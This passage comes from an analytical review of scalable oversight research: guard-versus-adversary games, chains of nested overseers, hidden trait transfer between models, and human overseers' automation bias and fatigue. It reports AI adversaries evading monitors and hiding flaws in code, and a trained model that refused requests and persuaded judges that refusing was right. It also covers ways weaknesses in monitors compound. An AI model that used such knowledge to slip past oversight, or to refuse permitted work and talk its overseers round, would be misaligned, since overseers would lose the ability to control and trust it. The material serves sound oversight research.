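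The adversaries' line may not have been flat. The paper calls it mostly constant, but the researchers' online summary says that both roles improved and that the trend was much cleaner for the monitors. With 13 models (Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play), a slight slope is hard to distinguish from a flat line.

### Why the gap alone doesn't determine the result

Wherever the adversary's curve is a straight line, the guard's lead in rating points is

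$$\text{lead} = L(g) - m\,\Delta$$

where g is the guard's general ability, Δ is the capability gap, m is the slope of the adversary's curve, and L(g) is the lead the guard would have over an adversary exactly as capable as itself. The gap matters only in proportion to m. If m is zero, as in the debate game, a wider gap does no harm.

Suppose guards and adversaries have equal game ratings at a general ability of 1200. The capability gap is 200 points in both columns:

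| Guard's chance of winning | Guard at 1200, adversary at 1400 | Guard at 1400, adversary at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard slope 1, adversary slope 0 | 50% | 76% |
| Guard slope 0, adversary slope 1 | 24% | 9% |

The same gap can give the guard anything from a comfortable win rate to a very low one. Success depends on the gap alone only if the two slopes are equal. The intercepts, the heights at which the lines start, also matter. If the game in the second row were harder for adversaries, so that every guard started 200 points higher, the guard's chances would be 50% and 24%.

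Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight method should give guards a head start and make their performance rise steeply with general capability, while adversaries' performance rises as little as possible. The steep rise for guards helps a company that can replace its monitor with a better model. It doesn't help human overseers, whose success depends on the size of their head start and how quickly adversaries improve with general capability.

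Jiang and colleagues use a simpler model in the theory behind their experiment on collaboration. They assume that accuracy without help rises with a single capability number, by the same function for judges and consultants, but they don't estimate the function. They also assume, rather than derive, that a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. This assumption fits the weak judges they tested, but it leaves out the difference between skill at judging and skill at misleading that the fitted curves are meant to capture.

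### How little of the range the data cover

The Chatbot Arena ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377. A difference of 274 points means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. The guard was the more capable model in about half of the 196 pairings, and it was more than 200 points behind the adversary in only 8.

So the curves cover guards that are slightly behind, level or ahead, and must be extrapolated to guards that are far behind. Engels and colleagues extrapolate to a gap of 400 points, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst models they tested, when they estimate that chains of overseers would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

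Extending a straight line beyond its data is risky when the theory predicts that the line will bend. Oversight will deteriorate faster than the line suggests if the guards' curve levels off first, and more slowly if the adversaries' curve does. The data below 1377 don't show which curve will level off first.

The debate curves are also based on only 20 questions from each dataset. A judge whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score 60% or 80% on 20 questions. Playing 13 different adversaries makes the judge's rating somewhat more stable, but every pairing uses the same 20 questions, so an unrepresentative selection affects them all. The BoolQ curves may be flat because debate works differently on its questions, or because of the particular 20 chosen.

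None of the games could establish the kind of safety figure that prompted the research, because 50 games per pairing can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. A guard would need a lead of 2,000 rating points to lose only one game in 100,000. Failure rates per game also aren't directly comparable to failure rates per hour of flight.

### Popularity as a measure of ability

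Engels and colleagues consider Chatbot Arena votes an imperfect but reasonable measure of general ability, and they suspect that voters' tastes explain some odd results among the weaker models in the counting game. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reviews broader complaints, citing research by Wu and Aji in which single Elo scores gave too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness. It also cites Boubdir and colleagues, who showed that Elo ratings can violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A should be better than C.

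The ratings also depend on who votes. *JudgeArena* (2026) took 2,000 Arena comparisons between 20 models and replaced the human voters with an AI judge. With its default judge, ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 points per model. *JudgeArena* describes this as a faithful approximation, which it may be for ranking models across a wide range, but 54 points is a fifth of the range of ability in the oversight games. The published margins of error for the 14 models, between 2 and 8 points, account only for chance variation in the votes, not for whether the votes measure the right thing.

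Random errors in measuring general ability usually make a fitted slope too shallow. For example, a fluent but not very capable model appears too far to the right on the graph, where its poor results pull the line down. The true slopes for both guards and adversaries may therefore be steeper than the fitted ones. If so, a wide gap is more dangerous than it looks in games where adversaries improve at all with general ability.

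Even a perfect measure of general ability might not predict skill at a particular game. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), 39 models played chess and nine other games. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a chess rating of 1459, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, had 1315. With those ratings, Gemini should score about 70% against Claude. Gemini also wrote about five times as much text per turn. The 14 models in the oversight games were all ordinary chatbots, not models trained to reason at length before answering, so the curves don't show how much a guard gains from thinking for longer.

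Ratings can also shift with the details of a test. *When Elo Lies* (2026) rated language models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The same model could receive very different ratings depending on the order of its submissions, which contests the researchers chose, and chance. The paper advises against comparing ratings unless the set-up is identical. The oversight games have a similar weakness, because the slopes come from only one set of instructions per game. A different set might have favoured the other side.

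### Adversaries that were only playing a part

Every adversary in these games was a commercial or open chatbot that was instructed, but not trained, to misbehave. Chatbots are trained to be honest and harmless, so some follow such instructions only weakly or, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, not at all. If more capable models follow them less, this would flatten the adversaries' curves and make oversight look more robust than it is.

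Training could also move a model off the curve. The curves assume that general ability largely determines how well a model plays each role, but a model rewarded for getting past a particular guard could become much better at that without gaining general ability. The Llama model that learned to refuse requests and persuade its judge that refusing was right also fooled far more capable judges. Training can help guards too, as it helped CriticGPT find bugs.

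Engels and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, did not include any such training. They suggest applying the same method to more realistic settings, including training on human feedback and experiments in which a monitor must control an untrusted AI agent. In those settings, each model's rating as an adversary would depend on how long it had trained against the guard, so a graph with only general ability on its horizontal axis would need a second axis for this training.

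## Chains of overseers: success probability and the best number of steps

If a capability gap is too wide for one overseer, a company can use nested oversight, in which each newly trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. More steps make each gap smaller, but oversight can fail at every step. Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to calculate the number of steps that gives a chain the best chance of success.

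### The product formula

The model treats each link as one game between a guard and a more capable adversary. The guards have to win every game, and the result of one game doesn't affect the next. The chain's chance of success is therefore the product of the links' chances. If each of ten links succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. For the chain to reach 95%, each link would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

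Let the general gap G be the final adversary's general ability minus the first guard's, and let the domain gap D be the final adversary's game rating minus the first guard's. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to the game rating of guards and adversaries alike. An adversary with the same general ability as its guard then leads by D − G points in the game. If D − G is negative, the guard leads.

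In a chain of n equal steps, each adversary is G/n points more capable than its guard, so it leads by D − G + G/n points. The Elo formula turns this lead into the guard's chance of winning, which is the same at every link. Multiplying n of these chances together gives

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Three examples show how differently extra steps can work out:

| Chain | Guard's lead over an equally capable adversary | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
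|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 800, D = 0 | 800 | 50% | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| G = 500, D = 300 | 200 | 15% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| G = 400, D = 500 | −100 | 5% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In the first chain, a single 800-point step cancels the guard's 800-point lead, so the game is even. With two 400-point steps, the guard keeps a 400-point lead in each game and wins 91% of the time, so the chain succeeds 83% of the time. Five steps are best, because a sixth adds slightly more risk than the smaller gaps remove. In the second chain, the guard's lead is so small that only one extra step is worth taking. In the third, any extra step lowers the chance of success.

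### When to add a step

Suppose the game favours guards so strongly that they rarely lose. The chain's chance of failing is then roughly the number of links times the chance that one link fails. Engels and colleagues proved that the best number of steps in this limit is

$$n = \frac{G \ln 10}{400}$$

or one step for every 174 points of general ability. For G = 800 the rule gives 4.6, close to the best whole number, five. A gap of 174 points is modest. On Chatbot Arena, it means that voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 73% of the time.

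When guards have a large lead at equal ability, a chain can make a widening gap much less damaging. For example, if the guard has an 800-point lead and the gap G doubles from 800 to 1,600, the chance of success falls from 50% to 1% with one step, but only from 88% to 78% with the best number of steps.

If the adversary is favoured at equal ability, one step is always best. Adding a step hurts the guard even when the game is balanced, with equally capable players each winning half the time. A guard that faces a 400-point gap in one step wins 1 game in 11. If the gap is split into two equal steps, the guard wins each game 1 time in 4.16, but it has to win both, which happens only 1 time in 17.3. When the adversary is favoured, the extra game lowers the guard's chances even more.

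A chain also doesn't help if guards no longer get better at the game as they get smarter. An intermediate guard would then do no better than the first one, so a single step would be best.

Guards and adversaries don't usually gain equally from general ability, so the steps of a real chain would differ in their chance of success. In Mafia, debate and the role-played escape, guards gain more, and Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps rises with the gap. This requires adversaries to improve at least a little with ability too. Otherwise, the first adversary in the chain would be as hard to beat as the last, and extra steps could only lower the chain's chance of success.

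In the game with hidden flaws in code, adversaries gain more than guards do and eventually overcome the guards' initial advantage. One step is best when the gap is small, two are best over a middle range, and one is best again when the gap is wider.

### Estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game to estimate how often a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for the escape game. They write in their online summary that the chance of success quickly falls towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper the chance for debate levels off near 50%.

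The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. The Mafia figure is worse than guessing. Villagers who vote at random win 47% of the time, so a single step with random voting would beat the estimate for the best possible chain.

The likely cause is extrapolation, since the models tested spanned only 274 points, enough for only one or two steps under the 174-point rule. The estimates are useful for comparing games with different slopes, but they are weak evidence of how often a particular company's chain would work.

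A single game also has no clear counterpart in practice, since a company would observe a new model many times before trusting it. Suppose a guard wins 90% of its games and the adversary makes ten independent attempts. If the adversary needs to get past the guard only once, it succeeds 65% of the time. But if one detected attempt is enough for the company to reject the model, even a guard that wins 10% of its games will expose the adversary 65% of the time. A link's reliability therefore depends heavily on whether a single missed attempt does irreversible harm.

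### Chains of training

Weak-to-strong training allows a more direct test, because researchers can train a real chain of models and compare it with a single step. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 with a chain of four models, each labelling training examples for the next larger one. On chess puzzles, the chain recovered more of the performance gap than direct training, especially for the largest students, and accuracy no longer levelled off as students got larger. In preliminary experiments, the chain brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

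The researchers note that, of the three tasks, only chess had a PGR that fell as the gap widened, so it had the most to gain from smaller steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because a chain should help even if PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 50%, the intermediate model's ceiling is 70%, the strongest model's ceiling is 90%, and PGR is always 50%. Direct training takes the strongest model to 70%. In a chain, the intermediate model reaches 60% and the strongest model reaches 75%.

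This calculation assumes that a model trained by a weaker one is as good a teacher as any other model with the same score. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found a case in which this assumption failed. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, starting with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Each larger student then wrote its own solutions, and its teacher's probabilities for each token served as the reward. They ran eight chains, some using every model size and others skipping sizes.

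| Student in the main experiments of Bao and colleagues | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 76.8% |

All eight chains did worse than direct teaching, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences are small but consistent in direction. The smallest model scored 39.8% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model it trained scored 53.0%, yet the smallest model was the better teacher for the 3-billion-parameter model. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the original teacher learned. They describe the result as a reversal of the earlier chess finding, but the task and training method both differed. Direct teaching also worked well here even across the widest gap, which left less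 room for a chain to improve on it.

Results on chess puzzles were better when the chain had access to correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without filtering, the final model solved 39.1% of puzzles, compared with 38.1% when the smallest model trained it directly. Their filter for unreliable labels raised these figures to 48.2% and 44.1%, respectively. Training on filtered labels from the 8-billion-parameter model, without a chain of smaller models behind it, gave 46.1%.

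The filtered chain beat training on the same number of correct labels, which gave 40.0%. Most of that advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. In the one-step version, students trained on those puzzles with the official answers did almost as well as students trained on them with the weak model's answers. The filter needs known solutions to train on, so the successful chain did not rely on the previous model alone. A chain that led beyond human ability might not have such solutions.

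An intermediate model can also help when goals conflict. In experiments from *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), weak models taught stronger ones to prefer harmless answers while the training also rewarded helpfulness. The conflict caused some new errors, many of them on examples that the strong model understood but the weak one didn't. Placing one intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the final model, Mistral-7B, raised accuracy and reduced the share of new errors that fell on such examples. The paper suggests that the intermediate model understood some of the examples that the weak supervisor didn't. It calls errors on such examples deception, but they don't show that the strong model meant to mislead anyone.

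### Chains of critiques

Another kind of chain keeps the same human overseer and adds layers of review, on the idea that a critique of a critique may be easier to assess than the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, first tested this with 32 people who reviewed one another's answers. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for people who answered directly to 83% for those who compared two answers, 91% for those who also saw two critiques, and 94% with a third layer. A majority vote among lower-level reviews, with about the same total effort, gave at most 91%.

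The third layer didn't help when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions with a 72-billion-parameter model, people scored 44% unaided, 69% with one layer, 70% with two and 66% with three. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy also peaked at the second layer, both on mathematics and on an English test. The peak at two layers is tentative, because each human test with the larger model used only 64 questions and the declines with the smaller model were between 1.5 and 5 points. On the mathematics questions, the models' own accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer, so people had little new to learn from a longer chain.

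### When the links aren't independent

Engels and colleagues measured single games, and they acknowledge that dependence between links could make errors compound or shrink. Ten links that each succeed 95% of the time give the chain a 60% chance of success if they fail independently, 95% if they always fail together, and 50% if no two ever fail together.

Shared blind spots can therefore make a chain more likely to succeed than the product formula predicts. But they also remove the chance that a later overseer will notice what an earlier one missed, which the formula leaves out. Accurate models tend to make similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so a more capable successor won't necessarily catch its predecessor's mistakes. And if the tests used to estimate each link's reliability have the same blind spots, the 95% estimate will be too high for every link.

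An early failure is especially dangerous because a compromised overseer helps shape every later system. It could do this without writing anything suspicious. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher model that is told to be obsessed with cats but writes only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

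*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one harmless trait through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. The trait weakened sharply in the first generation, then more and more slowly. Between the first and tenth generations, its effect on behaviour fell by about 60%, while its trace in the model's activations fell by less than a quarter. A company that tested only behaviour would find the trait harder to notice with each generation, even though much of it remained in the activations.

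However, each generation started from the same base model, so the trait may pass less easily between the different models in an oversight chain. The experiment also used a form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to that method.

Screening the training data may not stop such traits from passing to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student picked up a preference for an animal from paraphrased text, even when the text contradicted the preference. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

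Using several unrelated teachers may also help. In a small experiment, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) measured how well a student learned to recognise digits through a hidden channel in its teachers' outputs. The student's accuracy was 64.3% with one teacher, 34.8% with two that had different random starting points, and 19.8% with five. This is evidence that diversity among teachers can disrupt hidden transfer, but the teachers could still share mistakes from their training data.

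The original overseers can also check the final system directly. Suppose a chain of ten links, each 95% reliable, has a 40% chance of producing a compromised system. If an independent check by the original overseers catches half of those, the chance of an undetected failure falls to 20%. Without the check, the company would have to make each link 97.8% reliable to get the same result. But the original overseers face the full capability gap, so they can reliably check only properties that are easy to verify. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, recommends independent review and fresh tests of whether oversight still works after each change to the improvement process.

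### Repeated chains

A developer that keeps building stronger systems will need nested oversight more than once. Engels and colleagues consider what happens if a chain runs at regular intervals and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each chain fails with probability p and the interval is τ, the time until the chance of having kept control drops to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

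They call this the control half-life. If chains run once a year and fail 40% of the time, the half-life is 1.4 years. If they fail 1% of the time, it is 69 years, but running them monthly cuts it to less than six years. Monthly chains would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700 to have a half-life of a century.

Engels and colleagues call p the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to an apocryphal story, Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000. If p were three in 100,000, monthly chains would have a half-life of about 1,900 years.

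The formula treats p as constant, but p would probably rise if each chain had to start from humans and reach a more capable system than the chain before. A developer could instead start each chain from the last system it trusted. The repeated chains would then form one long chain, and an unnoticed early failure would affect every later chain.

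## People checking AI systems that outperform them on average

When a person and a more accurate AI system disagree, the person is usually wrong. Suppose the AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

They disagree on 230 questions, and the AI is right about 190 of them, or 83%. A person who overrides the AI at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, which is what the person would score alone. Never overriding it leaves accuracy at 95%. At best, the person could correct the 40 mistakes in the bottom left and raise accuracy to 99%.

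To do any of this, the person needs some sign of when the AI is wrong. Suppose the person feels suspicious about the AI's answer in 30 of those 40 cases, and in 10 of the 190 where the AI is right and the person wrong. Overriding only the suspicious answers raises accuracy to 97%. For a sign to help, it must be more than 4.75 times as common among the 40 as among the 190. That threshold is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's:

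$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

where a is the AI's accuracy and h the person's. If the AI improves to 99%, the threshold rises to almost 25. The same suspicions would then lower accuracy, from 99% to 98.6%, even though the person is as perceptive as before.

### Human-AI teams and the better partner alone

In experiments, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, much as an overseer would.

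On average, human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments produced both outcomes with the same design. On identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

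Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a widening capability gap harms oversight in two ways, because the person needs a clearer sign of error and is less able to recognise one.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. The 0.35 figure also rests on just 171 results, because few experiments measured how well the AI did alone, which is needed to tell whether a person improved on the AI or held it back.

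Medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which doctors diagnosed or managed cases with help from a language model. Doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the trials.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Average scores don't show how people respond when the AI is wrong, so some experimenters plant mistakes in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings supposedly suggested by an AI system.

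| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, the first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

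Training in how to evaluate AI output doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM. Doctors who were given only sound recommendations scored 84.9%. Those who were given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points.

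*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw the AI's answers and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

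In 219 cases, either the AI's answer or the doctor's first answer was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these, or 78%. The doctors accepted 110 of the AI's 171 right answers and kept 31 of their own 48, so they ended up right 141 times. They would have been right 171 times if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

The AI's citations could mislead doctors. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control how convincing the citations were. Missing support was a real warning sign, but too weak a reason to override the AI. When the two disagreed and the doctor saw no support for the AI's answer, the AI was right 50 times and the doctor 25.

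It is less clear whether people catch more errors when they can read the AI's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, some with diagnoses from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while a diagnosis without an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

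Their data on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30% of cases when they saw its reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning version was also right slightly more often. When GPT-4 offered several possible diagnoses, radiologists agreed with its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors benefited much less from AI output when it was biased, and that adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the benefit.

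Over-reliance can look rare when studies measure it across all observations, including those in which the AI was right. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), for example, doctors adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of observations. The figure would be the same if the AI made harmful errors in 0.2% of observations and doctors adopted every one.

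People sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares scans that an AI read first with scans that a radiologist read first. The second reader had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

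A correct judgment may not lead to the right action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainees saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still chose the follow-up care that matched the wrong estimate. An experiment that recorded only their classifications would have counted these cases as successes.

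### Combining separate verdicts

Another approach is to collect a person's verdict without showing them the AI's, then choose which to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. It checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave that verdict.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored only 60.5% and the majority vote 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which biases that figure upward, but a range of other cutoffs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

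They then tested nine kinds of help for people judging the uncertain sentences. Only search results with quotations selected by the AI significantly improved people's accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

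Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The AI's verdict and confidence score together also caused over-reliance, while the verdict alone had no significant harmful effect. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't help people even when the AI was right.

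With the quotations, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. But as raters gained experience, their unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7% and the quotations stopped helping. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Combining separate verdicts still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy.

Results on two broader sets of tasks suggest that fact-checking was a favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, reasoning, long texts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks, such as spotting lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. The table compares people's group verdicts with GPT-5-mini's in the first study and a Claude Sonnet model's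 in the second.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People's group verdict | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right and AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |

People had less to contribute where the gap was wider, though the studies also used different tasks and models. If people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right and the AI wrong on about 16% of the questions in the first study and 22% in the second. The actual figures were much lower because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Both studies left out tasks on which the AI was nearly perfect, so people may have less to add in everyday use.

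Even so, people complemented an AI better than another AI did. On Shi and colleagues' test questions, always choosing correctly between the people's answers and either of two AI models' answers would have given 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for always choosing correctly between the two models' answers.

It was hard to know when to choose the person's verdict over the AI's. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, too little to distinguish from chance in their study. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of human verdicts. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

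They also tried two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw three possible answers with short justifications. In the other, the AI divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Accuracy of people's group verdict | All questions | When the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 62.5% | 36–37% |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

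The smaller questions made people slightly more accurate overall but much less useful as overseers. People with either kind of assistance missed more of the detailed unsafe plans. The researchers caution that the assistance may not explain all the differences between groups. On some tasks, the assistants also couldn't search the web, although the AI models that people were compared with could.

### What a less able person can still notice

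A person can catch errors made by an AI that is better overall, sometimes because the person has information the AI lacks. For example, a shop assistant who remembers refunding a customer yesterday can stop an AI agent from issuing the same refund again.

People may also notice different things than the AI does. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at recognising social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

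An AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, could misjudge large groups of stones that formed a ring. Researchers discovered this by training another program to beat KataGo. A strong amateur then learned the technique and won without a computer's help. Because the amateur needed a program to find the weakness first, the case is better evidence for searching systematically for blind spots than for relying on people to notice them.

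Consistency checks can expose a mistake even when the person doesn't know the right answer. Suppose an AI gives a treaty a 40% chance of passing by 2030 and a 30% chance of passing by 2035. The second probability can't be lower than the first, so at least one of them is wrong. The person doesn't know which, and a system that makes the same mistake every time will pass the check. The 50 repeated fact-checks worked as a consistency check because the AI was less reliable on sentences where the results disagreed. The monitors in *The Oversight Gap* that compared two runs of the same request used a similar check.

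Breaking a task into steps can help if each step is easier to check than the whole, but the steps must cover the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide up questions it was uncertain about. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and didn't improve on any of the three deception tasks. For a conversation about gardening, the model asked people about the gardening advice but never about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from small numbers of questions, but they show the risk of letting an AI decide which parts of its work people check.

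Several people who independently reach the same conclusion can also be right to overrule a better system. If one person who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the AI is probably right. If three such people all disagree with it and their mistakes are independent, they are right 77% of the time. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence if they share mistakes, as people with the same training may.

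### Rare errors and tired reviewers

As an AI improves, reviewers see fewer errors, and a larger share of their objections are mistaken. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who catches 90% of its mistakes but also objects to 5% of its correct answers will raise about 509 objections per 10,000 answers, and only nine will be right. A reviewer who learns this from experience may reasonably stop objecting. The experiments with planted errors can't show how quickly reviewers stop, because the AI's advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the test cases.

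People can also miss something obvious when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. A reviewer with a checklist of known AI failures could similarly miss a new kind of failure.

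*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 assessments, about 7%, and right advice led them to correct a mistaken one in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

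*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users were more likely to accept an AI's output when they found it harder to verify. If this holds generally, a wide capability gap would be especially dangerous, because people would trust the AI's work more as it became harder for them to judge.

Reviewers of AI agents also face frequent requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to step in when it fails, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. They base their argument on earlier research and users' accounts, and don't measure how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose attention or skill.

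Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how fatigue could affect a human reviewer. A filter sends the reviewer an agent's riskier actions and allows the rest. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one until reliability reaches 20%. By the 45th action, the reviewer has only a 60% chance of catching a dangerous one.

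The test used 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. When the reviewer had to check all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the filter sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. Checking fewer actions was safer because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived.

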